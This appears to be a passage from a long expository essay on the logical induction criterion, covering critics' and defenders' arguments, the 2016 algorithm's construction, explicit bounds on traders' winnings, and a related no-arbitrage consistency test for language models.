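The copy is efficient only if its table of old prices is finite, which is true if the reasoner gives nonzero prices to finitely many sentences a day, as the 2016 algorithm does. But the general definition of a market allows infinitely many nonzero prices on one day, and then the argument can fail. For example, the prices on day 1 could contain the answers to infinitely many questions about remote digits of pi. A trader could keep using those answers forever, but would lose them if that day's prices were changed.

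For ordinary reasoners, though, the theorem fully supports the critics. If you replace a logical inductor's prices on the first N days with any others, it is still a logical inductor. If you instead keep those prices but price both A and "not A" at a third from then on, it no longer is. An auditor who inspected a reasoner's prices every day for a thousand years therefore could not establish whether it met the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues use the freedom to change prices on finitely many days when they prove that a logical inductor remains one after it conditions on new axioms. The proof divides by a price that might be close to zero on finitely many days, so they reset the price to 1 on those days.

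Vanessa Kosoy, who had written a paper with a similar guarantee for forecasting, replied to Rob that his criticism mostly amounted to saying that the results are asymptotic, and that this is true of half of theoretical computer science. Her comparison is fair as far as the definitions go. An algorithm that wastes 10<sup>100</sup> steps on each of its first million inputs can still run in polynomial time, and nobody rejects the definition for that reason.

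A commenter named Alex thought the comparison failed for a different reason. He wrote that an asymptotic result is encouraging when the cases where it holds also tend to have good finite results. An algorithm that takes n¹² steps is too slow to use, but finding one gives people reason to hope for a practical method. An exponential-time algorithm for a problem known to have no polynomial-time solution gives no such hope, and he thought logical induction was in roughly that position. On this view, the trouble is that the criterion has no track record of leading to good behaviour in practice, whereas computer scientists have decades of experience with polynomial-time algorithms that turned out to be usable.

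### Five poor reasoners

Some bad reasoners meet the criterion and others do not, and it is not always obvious which.

| Reasoner | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sets nonsense prices for 10<sup>100</sup> days, then those of a logical inductor | Passes | It differs from a logical inductor on finitely many days |
| Prices one theorem at a cent until the process publishes it, and is otherwise a logical inductor | Passes | Every theorem has a proof, which the process reaches on some finite day |
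| Prices every sentence at 1/2 for ever | Fails | A trader can sell it contradictions |
| Prices every sentence at 1/2 until the process proves or disproves it | Fails | A trader can keep finding unpublished sentences that are sure to be true |
| Makes errors every day for ever, but only where no efficient trader can keep finding them | Passes | Each trader meets the errors on finitely many days |

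Even if each day lasted one second, 10<sup>100</sup> days would be vastly longer than the age of the universe. The second reasoner does less damage, but its error could concern a fact on which a decision depends, since the criterion takes no account of a theorem's importance. A trader who bought a million shares at a cent would make 990,000 dollars when the proof appeared. Another could double its order every day until then and make far more, but its gains would still be finite because the proof arrives on a definite day.

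A reasoner that prices every sentence at 1/2 can be exploited. It prices "A and not A" at 50 cents, though that sentence is false in every possible world, so a trader who sells one share of it a day is n/2 dollars ahead after n days, without having proved anything. Checking only sentences and their negations would miss this, because a share of each costs exactly a dollar in total.

The fourth reasoner is more sensible. It prices a sentence at 50 cents, meaning "I don't know", until it sees a proof, and it is never wrong about anything the process has published. In the standard example, the process has published only proofs of up to n characters by day n. A trader can therefore write a sentence of the form "B or not B" that is longer than n characters, which the process cannot have published yet. The sentence costs 50 cents and is worth a dollar in every possible world, and the trader can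 buy a new one each day.

The reasoner could fix this by checking how each sentence uses "and", "or" and "not", but it would still fail the criterion. The trader from the proof of provability induction could buy "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" for 50 cents and wait for the proof. Another trader could sell the claim that a remote digit of pi is a 7, also for 50 cents, when only one such claim in ten is true. So the criterion lets through some terrible reasoners but excludes one whose worst fault is declining to guess. Hacking proposed holding people only to the logical relations they know about, and that standard gives little reason to fault this reasoner.

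The 2016 algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues is an actual example of the last reasoner. Each day it writes down a finite list of prices, and every sentence not on the list has price zero. Infinitely many truths are therefore priced at zero every day, and so are the negations of most of them. A trader who named one of these truths and its negation, both priced at zero, could buy both shares for nothing and be sure of a dollar. The algorithm still meets the criterion because its list covers whatever the traders in its pool want to trade that day. Every efficient trader eventually enters the pool, and from then on the algorithm carefully chooses prices for the sentences that trader names.

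The same construction would allow much worse errors. There are infinitely many true sums of two whole numbers, and on any day the traders in the pool refer to only finitely many sentences. A designer could therefore choose a true sum each day that no trader in the pool refers to, and price it at one cent. The market would be badly wrong about simple arithmetic every day, forever, but it would still meet the criterion, because each trader refers to the mispriced sentences on only finitely many days. The market would fail if a single efficient program could keep up with the errors and bet on them at limited risk.

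Making the errors small would not help the designer if they were easy to find. Suppose the market prices a sentence and its negation so that on day n the pair costs 2⁻ⁿ dollars less than a dollar. By day 40 the error is less than a trillionth of a dollar. But a trader can buy 2ⁿ pairs on day n, since writing the number 2ⁿ takes only about n binary digits, and the trader then makes a riskless dollar every day.

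One participant in the discussion argued that this kind of pressure makes the criterion stronger than Rob allowed, because a single efficient trader can enforce consistency on a growing set of sentences, search for proofs in many ways, and check many statistical patterns at the same time. For example, suppose that on day n a trader looks at the first n² sentences, each paired with its negation. When a pair costs g dollars less than a dollar, the trader buys g pairs, which earns g² dollars in every possible world. When a pair costs g dollars more than a dollar, it sells g pairs and earns the same amount. These trades never lose money, so the criterion implies that the trader's total gains over all pairs and days are finite. After some day, the remaining gains must therefore total less than one cent. From then on, the market never misprices a pair on the growing list by 10 cents or more, because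 one such error would earn the trader a full cent.

This answers the worry that every pattern needs its own waiting period, because one day is enough for infinitely many pairs, including pairs that the trader has not reached yet. The same participant thought Rob was wrong to treat each trader as a mistake that the reasoner should have corrected. Any trader who knows a fact that the market has yet to learn can make money, so doing well against finitely many traders is already a lot to ask, and one day that works for all traders is too much. Rob did not dispute that such a day is impossible, but he took this as a reason to question the framework. He pointed out that nobody had used efficient traders as a standard for beliefs about mathematics before 2016. If the framework allows only a guarantee that is too weak and rules out the obvious stronger one, then perhaps it describes the problem at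 the wrong level of detail.

The argument about the versatile trader shows, without assuming anything about how the reasoner works, that the criterion excludes many kinds of systematic error. But it doesn't show when the reasoner stops making these errors. In the example, the 10-cent guarantee might begin on day 50 or on day 10<sup>100</sup>, and until then the market could price each member of every pair at a third.

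### Newton's method and a list of fractions

Rob later said that "asymptotic" had been an unclear word for his complaint. He objected that the definition of exploitation discards all information about speed. It distinguishes a trader who can make an infinite profit from one who cannot, but it does not record how quickly the market closes the gap the trader was using.

His comparison was with ways of finding a root of a function, a number at which the function is zero. For example, the square root of 2 is a root of f(x) = x² − 2. Newton's method starts from a guess x and follows the slope of the function to a better one, which in this case means replacing x with (x + 2/x)/2. Starting from 1, it gives:

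| Step | Guess | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 1.4166667 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 1.4142157 | 0.0000021 |
| 4 | 1.414213562375 | 0.0000000000016 |

The alternative is to list all the positive fractions in some arbitrary order, try one at each step, and keep whichever has brought the function closest to zero so far. This method converges too, because the function is continuous and the list includes fractions as close as we like to the square root of 2. But the list might begin with 10<sup>100</sup> fractions larger than a thousand, and after 10<sup>100</sup> steps the best guess would still be more than a thousand. Rob described this method as "trolling you by satisfying your technical criteria but not the intuitions behind them".

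Someone who knows only that a method converges cannot tell which of these two they have. Newton's method is useful because it also converges quickly, roughly doubling the number of correct digits at each step near a root like this one. Rob argued that abstract convergence results lead to practical algorithms only when someone has this kind of extra information, and the criterion supplies none.

The loss matters most when we want several good properties at once. Suppose each trader in a set corresponds to a property we want the reasoner to have, for example that by day n it has narrowed the gap that trader k exploits to a cent or less. We would like to conclude that at least some of these properties hold by a particular day. But the 2016 algorithm adds traders to its pool one after another, so only finitely many have influenced the prices by any given day. If we know only that the market meets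 the criterion, we cannot tell whether the trader we care about has entered, so we cannot conclude that any one of the properties holds on that day. Fletcher found this pointwise character of the guarantees the most interesting part of the post.

Kosoy noted that the traders do not have to enter one at a time. If each can make only limited bets, as in her own paper, the combined trader can include them all from the first day with smaller and smaller weights. The delay remains, because a trader with a tiny weight has a tiny influence on the prices. She considered this delay unavoidable. If two hypotheses make the same predictions until some distant date, nobody can tell them apart before then, and people likewise take longer to notice complicated patterns than simple ones.

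She replied to the root-finding comparison that proving some method converges to a root is trivial, while proving that any computable market meets the criterion is hard. A weak property can be worth proving if the proof is hard, because stronger results have to start from it. She compared the criterion to a classical result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about the merging of opinions. Roughly, forecasters who agree about which events are possible will make nearly the same forecasts once they have seen enough of the same evidence. Their paper has more than 500 citations, though it does not analyse how fast this happens. She agreed with Rob that merging of opinions is also too weak on its own. But the 2016 construction might have stronger properties than the criterion requires, just as Bayesian reasoning does more than merge opinions. She already knew of one such property, a limit on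 how much each trader can win, though it does not determine when the trader wins.

Kosoy also gave an example of a theoretical guarantee that came with no practical method. In statistical learning theory, a program that picks whichever model best fits its data will find nearly the best model available, provided the class of models is not too rich. Neural networks of a fixed size meet this condition. Finding the best fit for such a network is computationally intractable in general, so practitioners use gradient descent, an approximate method that works far better than anyone can yet explain. Kosoy expected that logical induction would also have efficient related algorithms that work on a large natural class of problems.

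These are good reasons to keep studying the criterion, but offering them concedes most of what Rob had claimed. He was asking whether meeting the criterion is evidence that a reasoner is any good. Kosoy told him that she skipped the verbal arguments in such papers and went straight to the equations, and that she was interested in whether logical induction is a valuable mathematical discovery. It can be a valuable discovery and still be a poor test of a reasoner. The analogy with neural networks even partly supports Rob, because nobody chooses a network based on the convergence theorem alone.

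### Stopping the list of traders

Rob's most vivid argument was a thought experiment that split the 2016 algorithm into two parts, a method for combining many traders into one and a way to cover all the efficient traders by working through an infinite list of them.

Suppose someone changes the program so that it stops adding traders after number 3↑↑↑3, which is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The program behaves exactly as before until it reaches that trader, which will never happen in anyone's lifetime, but the change destroys every guarantee that follows from the criterion.

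The altered program is not a logical inductor, because an efficient trader outside its finite pool can exploit it. A single polynomial limits the length of the sentences that traders in the pool can write on day n, and an efficient trader with a slightly larger polynomial can write longer ones. The program gives price zero to every sentence that nobody in its pool names. Each day, the outsider can therefore write a long enough sentence of the form "B or not B", buy it for nothing and be a dollar ahead in every possible world. Its gains grow without limit.

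The original and the altered program would give the same answers to every question anyone could ever ask them. Someone who prefers the original because it is a logical inductor therefore cannot base that preference on anything either program will do for them. Rob concluded that the change would not affect how useful the method for combining traders is. He thought this method might well lead to good practical algorithms, but the theorems about the criterion had not made him more optimistic about it.

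Kosoy denied that stopping the list does any special damage, because the truncated program still has the same guarantee against every trader it includes. For example, the theorem that prices of provable sentences tend to 1 needs one trader for each list of sentences and each margin of error. If the truncated program includes the trader for a given list and a 1% margin, the prices on that list still come within 1% of a dollar. Rob replied that one would have to work out again which guarantees survive, since the published theorems all assume that the market withstands every efficient trader. He added that infinitely many properties follow from the criterion, and the truncated program would keep only finitely many of them.

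Kosoy's point is correct, and it changes what we should value. If a finite pool is enough for practical purposes, the quality of the reasoner depends on which traders are in the pool and how early they enter. The criterion specifies neither, so any order of traders satisfies it, including one that begins with 10<sup>100</sup> useless strategies. In his post, Rob compared the algorithm to an "author-bot" that generates every possible string of characters in an arbitrary order. Such a program eventually prints every great novel, but that doesn't make it a great novelist.

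The two of them came closest to agreement on this question of order. Rob's example of a good order came from Vladimir Vapnik's method of structural risk minimisation. A statistician who does not know how complicated a curve to fit considers a nested series of model classes, each richer than the last, and lets the amount of data determine how far along the series to go. With unlimited data, any order would do, because the statistician would eventually reach the best class. With limited data, the method works because the simple classes come first, and their guarantees take effect soonest. Rob found the arbitrary order of traders as unsatisfying as an arbitrary order of model classes would be.

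Kosoy answered that the order of model classes is itself an outside assumption, a guess that simple models will often be good. A designer could make the same guess about traders by writing each one as a computer program with a time limit and giving it a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Programs that look for simple patterns would then influence the prices early. Rob said he would be interested in the results, which would be the real test of whether such methods could work in practice. A theorem that holds for every order must also hold for the worst one, so its guarantee cannot reflect the advantages of a good order.

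### Searching through strategies one could follow

In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, nostalgebraist raises a related objection to this whole style of theory. Many theories of ideal reasoning share a recipe. The theorist picks a class of practical strategies, ones that a real agent could carry out. The ideal agent searches the whole class for the strategies that have done best on the evidence so far, and follows them or an average weighted towards the best. This agent will rival the best practical strategy almost by definition, because it has access to all of them. But the search itself usually takes too much computation to be one of the practical strategies.

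In Solomonoff's theory the practical strategies are computable predictors, and the ideal predictor is uncomputable. In the 2016 algorithm they are polynomial-time traders, and the algorithm that combines them takes more than polynomial time. According to nostalgebraist, anyone who has to build a reasoner can learn very little from such an ideal. Even if it is a good idea to average over several models and favour simple ones, some strategy in the class already does so to the extent that a practical program can. The theory therefore adds only the extra benefit of doing these things on a scale that no practical program can manage.

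The gap in computing power between a logical inductor and its traders is unavoidable. Suppose a polynomial-time program could set the reasoner's prices, and consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". An efficient trader could run the same program to learn the price in advance. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader buys it; otherwise the sentence is false and the trader sells it. Either way, the trader makes at least 50 cents once the deductive process settles the sentence. By keeping only one such bet open at a time, it exploits the market. So no polynomial-time reasoner can meet the criterion, provided that the process eventually settles sentences about the reasoner's prices.

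The criterion cannot guide a choice between two polynomial-time reasoners, because both fail it, even if one is well calibrated and quick to notice patterns and the other prices everything at 1/2. The usual remedy is to limit the traders' computation, say to n² steps on day n. A reasoner with a lot of computing power could then meet the weaker standard, which would protect it from every pattern that traders can exploit within that limit. This protection is useful to a reasoner with far more computing power than the patterns require. A reasoner without that surplus has to decide which patterns to look for first, and the criterion doesn't help with that decision because any order satisfies it equally well.

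## How much a trader can win before the reasoner catches up

Someone who shares Rob's dissatisfaction with the criterion can still keep it and add numerical limits. The proof that the 2016 algorithm works already implies a limit, in dollars, on how much each efficient trader can win once the algorithm has taken it into account. This limit depends only on the trader's place in the algorithm's list and on how much the trader can lose. Garrabrant and colleagues build the algorithm from three smaller programs, MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm, and the limit follows from their combined guarantees.

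### Pricing against one trader

MarketMaker sets each day's prices so that one given trader gains almost nothing that day. The trader's strategy for the day is a formula that gives its orders at every possible set of prices, and MarketMaker has the big advantage of reading this formula before it chooses the prices.

Suppose the trader deals in a single sentence. At a price of p dollars, it buys 0.7 − p shares if p is below 0.7 and sells p − 0.7 shares if p is above 0.7. MarketMaker sets the price at 70 cents, so the trader does nothing. Another trader might buy one share a day at any price. If the price is one dollar, that trader can't profit, because a share is never worth more than a dollar.

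With many sentences, MarketMaker must find prices that an adjustment rule leaves unchanged. The rule raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and keeps the result between zero and one dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding shares to prices is odd, but it works. If the trader would buy a sentence, the rule raises its price unless the price is already a dollar. Similarly, if the trader would sell, the rule lowers the price unless it is already zero. At the unchanged prices, the trader therefore buys only at a dollar and sells only at zero, so it cannot gain in any world.

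Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because any continuous rule that maps a cube into itself leaves at least one point fixed. For the theorem to apply, orders have to vary continuously with price. If a trader bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at 50 cents or more, the rule would move every price, leaving no fixed point for MarketMaker to choose.

The exact prices may be irrational numbers, so MarketMaker uses nearby fractions. It tries one list of prices after another until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. It can check each list in finite time, since only the sentences the trader buys or sells matter, and those can be true or false in only finitely many ways. The allowance has to shrink from day to day because, with a fixed allowance of one cent, the trader might gain a cent every day forever, which would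 be exploitation. Since the allowance halves each day, the trader's total gain stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

The prices MarketMaker sets against a single trader can still be absurd. If that trader buys one share of A and one of "not A" every day, both prices rise to a dollar, and anyone who sold the pair would make a dollar a day. To produce reasonable prices, MarketMaker has to set them against a trader that represents all the others.

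### Holding a trader to a budget

Adding up all the traders' orders would not produce such a trader. Suppose one member of the pool wins a dollar a day forever while another loses the same amount. The pool breaks even, so MarketMaker's guarantee holds, but the winner is exploiting the market.

Budgeter removes this problem by capping each trader's losses at b dollars. Every day it calculates the trader's net worth in each world that is still possible, and if the day's order could take the loss past b in any of them, it scales the order down. Suppose a trader has a budget of one dollar, has already paid 60 cents for shares that may turn out to be worthless, and now orders two more shares at 50 cents each. In the worst world, the trader has 40 cents left and the new order would lose a dollar, so Budgeter multiplies the order by 0.4, and the trader gets 0.8 of a share. From the next day on,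 Budgeter blocks all of this trader's orders, because its original orders could have lost more than its budget. The block remains even if the deductive process later proves every sentence the trader bought.

With a budget of b dollars, Budgeter never changes the orders of a trader whose possible losses always stay below b dollars. Nobody can calculate in advance how much an arbitrary trader might lose, so the algorithm runs a copy of each trader with a budget of one dollar, another with two dollars, and so on. If a trader's possible losses are limited, some copy has a large enough budget to make exactly the same trades.

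### Merging the traders

TradingFirm combines all the copies into one trader. It numbers the traders 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2<sup>−k−b</sup>. These weights add up to one, with half going to trader 1's copies and a quarter to trader 2's. Trader k joins on day k, so the pool contains finitely many traders on any given day. Each trader has infinitely many copies, but the trader can have traded only a limited number of shares by that day. Copies with budgets above that number all place the same orders, so TradingFirm handles them as a single copy with their combined weight.

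Merging the orders also produces sensible prices, as a pool of two traders shows. Leave out the budgets and give the traders weights of 1/2 and 1/4. Both deal in the same sentence. One buys 0.7 − p shares at price p and the other buys 0.2 − p, selling when these numbers are negative. The merged order is

$$\tfrac12(0.7-p)+\tfrac14(0.2-p)=0.4-0.75\,p,$$

which is zero at a price of about 53 cents. This is the average of 70 and 20 cents, with the 70 counting double. At that price the first trader's weighted order is to buy 1/12 of a share and the second's is to sell 1/12 of a share, so in effect they are betting against each other. Whatever one wins, the other loses.

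The full algorithm repeats this every day with a growing pool of traders. On day n, TradingFirm expresses the merged orders as a formula, and MarketMaker finds prices at which the pool as a whole gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars.

### What a day's prices cost

Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions for clarity rather than to make the algorithm fast, and its running time is undefined until someone fixes the order of the traders and prices. For a rough idea of the computation involved, suppose the pool deals in only ten sentences and MarketMaker tries prices in whole cents. There are 101¹⁰ price lists, or about 10<sup>20</sup>, and it may have to check each one in up to 1,024 worlds. A computer that checked a billion lists a second could take about 3,500 years to try them all. The real search needs finer fractions as the days pass, because the allowance keeps halving, and the traders may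 name more sentences every day.

A designer could use more computation each day, for example by admitting a thousand traders at the start, and have the prices settle in fewer days. Garrabrant and colleagues expect some trade-off of this kind for every logical inductor and leave its size as an open problem. They prove that, for any logical inductor, no computable function can give, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of a dollar.

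### Three dollars divided by a weight

A limit on winnings does not face this obstacle. If trader k's possible losses always stay below a budget of b dollars, and its winnings on some day are w dollars in a world that is still possible, then the pool's net worth in that world is w × 2<sup>−k−b</sup> plus whatever all the other copies have made or lost.

The copy of trader j with budget c can lose at most c dollars, which its weight reduces to c × 2<sup>−j−c</sup>. Over all traders and all budgets, the losses come to at most

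$$\sum_{j\ge1}2^{-j}\,\sum_{c\ge1}c\,2^{-c}=1\times 2=2 \text{ dollars},$$

since 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2. MarketMaker keeps the whole pool's gain below one dollar. Therefore

$$w\cdot 2^{-k-b}-2<1,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad w<3\times 2^{k+b}.$$

Garrabrant and colleagues use both constants to prove that no efficient trader exploits the algorithm's market. They only need w to be finite, but the same two inequalities give this bound on winnings. The bound means that a trader can win only what the rest of the pool loses, plus the dollar that MarketMaker's rounding allows.

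For trader 20 with a budget of one dollar, the bound on winnings is 3 × 2²¹ = 6,291,456 dollars. At one cent a day, the trader can keep winning for about 1.7 million years before reaching it.

| Trader | Budget | Most it can win | Time at one cent a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $12 | 3.3 years |
| 10 | $1 | $6,144 | 1,700 years |
| 20 | $1 | $6.3 million | 1.7 million years |
| 20 | $10 | $3.2 billion | 880 million years |
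| 100 | $1 | $7.6 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> years |

The figures in years are based on a 24-hour market day, which the theory does not require. If a market day lasted a second, trader 20 would need only 20 years. In the 2016 algorithm, though, a day lasts as long as it takes to search for prices.

The bound excludes what a trader wins before it joins the pool. The algorithm ignores trader 20 until day 20, and before then the trader can win up to a dollar on every share it trades. If it trades one share a day, it can win at most 19 dollars in that time. But an efficient trader can order 2<sup>n²</sup> shares on day n, because writing that number takes only about n² binary digits, so on day 19 it could win up to 2<sup>361</sup> dollars. The figures in the table therefore apply to trader k only from day k on.

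### Kosoy's inequality

Vanessa Kosoy found a more general bound while working on a different problem. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses a market, which Kosoy calls a forecaster, to predict a sequence of observations. An incomplete model describes some features of the sequence and leaves the rest open. For example, it might require every second bit to repeat the bit before it and allow the other bits to be anything. Given a countable list of such models, the forecaster's predictions almost surely converge to each model on the list that is true of the sequence. She calls the traders gamblers and sets the forecasts so that together they never make a net profit.

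The theorem in her paper is about the limit and gives no rates. In the 2017 discussion with Rob, she pointed out that keeping track of the finite terms in the proof gives more. For any gambler k, day m, budget b and sequence of observations x, if

$$\inf_{n\le m}\ \Sigma V_{\min}\,G^{k}_n(x_{:n-1})>-b,$$

then

$$\sup_{n\le m}\ \Sigma V_{\max}\,G^{k}_n(x_{:n-1})\ \le\ \frac{\sum_{j,c}\xi(j)\,\zeta(c)\,c}{\xi(k)\,\sum_{c>b}\zeta(c)}.$$

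The symbols are as follows.

- $x_{:n-1}$ is the first n − 1 observations.
- $\Sigma V_{\min}\,G^{k}_n$ is the lowest total that gambler k's first n bets could still come to, given those observations, and $\Sigma V_{\max}\,G^{k}_n$ is the highest.
- ξ(k) is the weight of gambler k, and ζ(c) is the share of a gambler's weight that goes to its copy with budget c.
- The sum on top runs over all gamblers j and all budgets c, and is the most that the whole pool can lose.
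- The sum below the line runs over the budgets larger than b, because gambler k's copies with those budgets all make the same bets as gambler k itself.

If a gambler has stayed within a budget of b up to day m, it has won at most the pool's greatest possible loss divided by the weight of the gambler's unrestricted copies. This holds from the start if every gambler is in the pool from the first day. Kosoy thought this was possible for the gamblers in her own proof.

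With the weights of the 2016 algorithm, ξ(k) = 2<sup>−k</sup> and ζ(c) = 2<sup>−c</sup>, the numerator is 2 and the denominator is 2<sup>−k−b</sup>, so Kosoy's bound is 2 × 2<sup>k+b</sup>, compared with 3 × 2<sup>k+b</sup> in the earlier derivation. The earlier bound is larger because MarketMaker allows one dollar for rounding. Kosoy proves that exact prices exist and does not have to compute them, so her pool gains nothing. For trader 20 with a one-dollar budget, her bound is about 4.2 million dollars.

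In the general form, the bounds also depend heavily on the weights. They change a great deal with the weights in Kosoy's paper, where a gambler's weight falls with the square of its place in the list and a copy's weight falls with the cube of its budget.

| Place in the list | Bound with weights that halve each time | Bound with Kosoy's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 | $13 |
| 20 | $4.2 million | $5,400 |
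| 1,000 | $4 × 10<sup>301</sup> | $13 million |

These figures are for a budget of one dollar and come from the same inequality. Kosoy's weights are slightly worse for the first gambler on the list and far better for those further down. The criterion gives no reason to prefer either set of weights, since both produce a market that no gambler on the list can exploit.

### Amounts and dates

Kosoy called this something like a bound on the number of mistakes and compared it to the standard guarantees in online learning, the branch of learning theory in which forecasters get their data one item at a time. She did not claim that it limits how long convergence takes.

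The simplest guarantee of that kind is easy to prove. Suppose 1,000 experts predict each day whether it will rain, and one of them is never wrong. A forecaster who does not know which one can follow the majority of the experts who have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the forecaster is wrong, at least half of those experts are wrong too, and they drop out. After nine mistakes, only the expert who is never wrong is left, so the forecaster makes at most nine mistakes. Those mistakes can come at any time. If the experts all agree for a thousand years, the forecaster may still make all nine after that.

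Much of the difference between nine mistakes and six million dollars comes from how the trader bets. Suppose trader 20 keeps finding provable sentences priced at 99 cents. If it buys one share at a time, it needs 629 million proofs to win 6.3 million dollars. If it instead starts with a dollar and stakes everything each time, its money grows by about 1% with every proof. Its losses never exceed a dollar, so the copy with a two-dollar budget makes the same trades, and the bound for that copy is 12.6 million dollars. The trader would exceed that bound after about 1,630 proofs. The 2016 algorithm can therefore offer this trader at most about 1,630 such bargains after the trader joins the pool. This limit grows in proportion to k + b, just as the forecaster's number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of the number of experts.

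The 1,630 bargains could still be spread over any length of time. If each proof takes ten times as long to arrive as the one before, the last arrives around day 10<sup>1629</sup>. A trader may also do nothing for a billion years and then start to win, or win its whole six million in a day by buying millions of shares at a tiny price just before a proof appears.

There is an exception for trades that pay off immediately, because the trader can then raise its stakes so fast that a limit on money becomes a limit on time. Suppose trader 20 looks each day at one sentence and its negation. If the pair costs g dollars less than a dollar, it buys 2ⁿ × g pairs on day n, and if the pair costs g dollars more, it sells that many. Either way it earns 2ⁿ × g² dollars in every possible world, with no risk and no waiting for a proof. The bound of 6,291,456 dollars therefore implies

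$$g<\sqrt{6\times 2^{\,20-n}}\quad\text{on every day } n\ge 20.$$

The pair's price is within 8 cents of a dollar by day 30 and within a quarter of a cent by day 40. So the 2016 algorithm corrects this kind of mistake by a specific date, soon after the trader joins the pool. But the dates would be much later for a trader further down the list, and no such calculation is available for sentences that need a proof.

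Another advantage of a winnings bound over the criterion is that a market can break it on a particular day. A reasoner could price a sentence and its negation at a third each for 10<sup>100</sup> days, then become a logical inductor, and still meet the criterion. But the same trader would have won over $7 million from it by day 25, more than trader 20 could ever win from the 2016 algorithm. An auditor who knew the list of traders and their weights could reject the reasoner that day. This is the best argument for adding numerical bounds to the criterion, since the combined standard excludes reasoners that the criterion alone allows, and the 2016 algorithm is a computable market that meets it.

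Kosoy hoped for better bounds than this one. She expected that one could bound the gap between the forecaster's probabilities and the range that a true incomplete model allows, summed over all days, in terms of the gambler's weight ξ(k). Her paper proves that a closely related total is almost surely finite but does not give its size.

### Which traders go first

All these bounds get worse as the trader's weight shrinks, so how useful they are depends on which traders have large weights. Kosoy proposes favouring short programs by giving each trader a weight of 2<sup>−length</sup>, where length is the size of its program in bits. Rob had wondered whether an ordering by complexity is computable, and Kosoy answered that computing it is easy as long as every program has a time limit.

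Kosoy's rule improves on a plain list by giving a 20-bit program a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>. If a list runs through programs in order of length, 20-bit programs come as far down as about the two-millionth place, and halving the weight at every place gives a program there a weight of around 2<sup>−2,000,000</sup>. With Kosoy's weights in the 2016 algorithm, the bound on winnings for a 20-bit trader with a one-dollar budget would be the 6.3 million dollars from the earlier example.

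But real programs are longer than that. A trader that takes 100 characters to write has about 800 bits, so its bound would be about 4 × 10<sup>241</sup> dollars. The bound also depends on the programming language. If translating a trader from one language to another adds 1,000 bits, its bound grows by a factor of 10<sup>301</sup>. Solomonoff's ideal predictor depends on the language too, but only mildly, because the extra bits add a fixed amount to its total error. Kosoy did not know whether two languages would give similar logical inductors, and she thought the time limits would complicate the question because translation takes time.

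*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) concludes that no computable function of a trader's description length can bound how long the trader takes to profit. This is because a short trader can wait for a long-running program to stop before it places its first bet. The Busy Beaver function gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it stops, and it outgrows every computable function.

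In response to the whole proposal, Rob argued that if the results depend on a good ordering, the ordering deserves the credit rather than the criterion. He thought that structural risk minimisation had a mathematical basis for its order. Vapnik splits the expected error on new data into the error on the existing data and a term that grows with the richness of the model class. That term is large when the sample is small, which is a reason to prefer a simple class. Rob saw no such reason for the order of the traders in the 2016 algorithm.

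Kosoy regarded Vapnik's order as an outside assumption too, and pointed out that Vapnik's method works with any order. It applies to any countable list of hypotheses, because the classes get richer if the first contains the first hypothesis, the second contains the first two, and so on. If the list starts with a billion absurd hypotheses, the method will need an enormous sample before it reaches a good one. Fitting a polynomial works well in practice because people start with low degrees, and most functions they meet are fairly smooth. She thought the weight ξ(k) played the same role in her inequality, since a gambler with a tiny weight can win many bets before the forecaster catches up.

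Kosoy's comparison is convincing about Vapnik, but it does not answer Rob's point about credit. The bound of three dollars divided by the weight holds for any choice of weights, so the market meets the criterion as long as every efficient trader has a positive weight, although the sizes of the weights determine how well the reasoner does in any period that matters to anyone. Kosoy's side can fairly reply that, whatever weights a designer chooses, the merging method limits the winnings of every trader on the list, which an arbitrary collection of good habits would not do.

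### A profit limit for a single test

The limit form is still the usual way to state the theory. *Math for AI safety* (September 2026), a survey for mathematicians, states the criterion that way and gives no figure for the trader's profit. A preprint from the same month gives one, but for a simpler problem with no days and no deductive process.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) tests language models by treating their probabilities as prices. A bookmaker may combine bets on at most k logically related claims, with a total stake of one share. The model passes at level (k, ε) if no such combination guarantees a profit above ε. If a reasoner prices A and "not A" at a third each, the bookmaker does best by buying half a share of each, which costs 1/3 of a dollar and always pays 1/2, for a sure profit of 1/6. This profit equals the distance from a third to the nearest consistent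 price, one half. Dragonevskiy shows that the largest sure profit always equals the distance to the nearest consistent prices when the bookmaker can bet on all the claims.

This standard orders bookmakers by how many claims they combine, starting with two. The ordering has a practical basis, since a computer can check the standard in polynomial time when that number is fixed, whereas checking full consistency is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. Dragonevskiy predicted that training a model against combinations of one size would make it consistent on new examples of that size but not on larger ones. In the experiments, training carried over to an untrained, higher-level pattern in every run, which fits the prediction poorly.

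Dragonevskiy found that a bookmaker could make a sure profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked against models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters by asking about the same claim in different formats, or about a claim and its negation. Training against the bookmaker cut the profit from negations about a hundredfold, but half the runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewards calibration fixed this, and the training then met every preregistered criterion without reducing accuracy. But at 7 billion parameters, the model with almost no measurable inconsistency was also almost completely certain on most items. This bookmaker can't profit from a model that gives a claim 100% and its negation 0%, even if the claim is false.

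## Why no standard can name the day

A winnings bound limits how much a trader can take from the reasoner, but not when. Rob wanted to know how well the reasoner would be doing on a particular day, which the criterion does not determine. This is a defect of the criterion only if another standard could supply dates. Otherwise, it is a fact about reasoners with limited computing power.

In the 2017 discussion, Sam Eisenstat, who defended the criterion, argued that there is no single day by which a reasoner is safe from all traders. Alex Mennen, who criticised it, argued that no program can work out how long to wait before a price is close to its final value.

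### An answer written into the program

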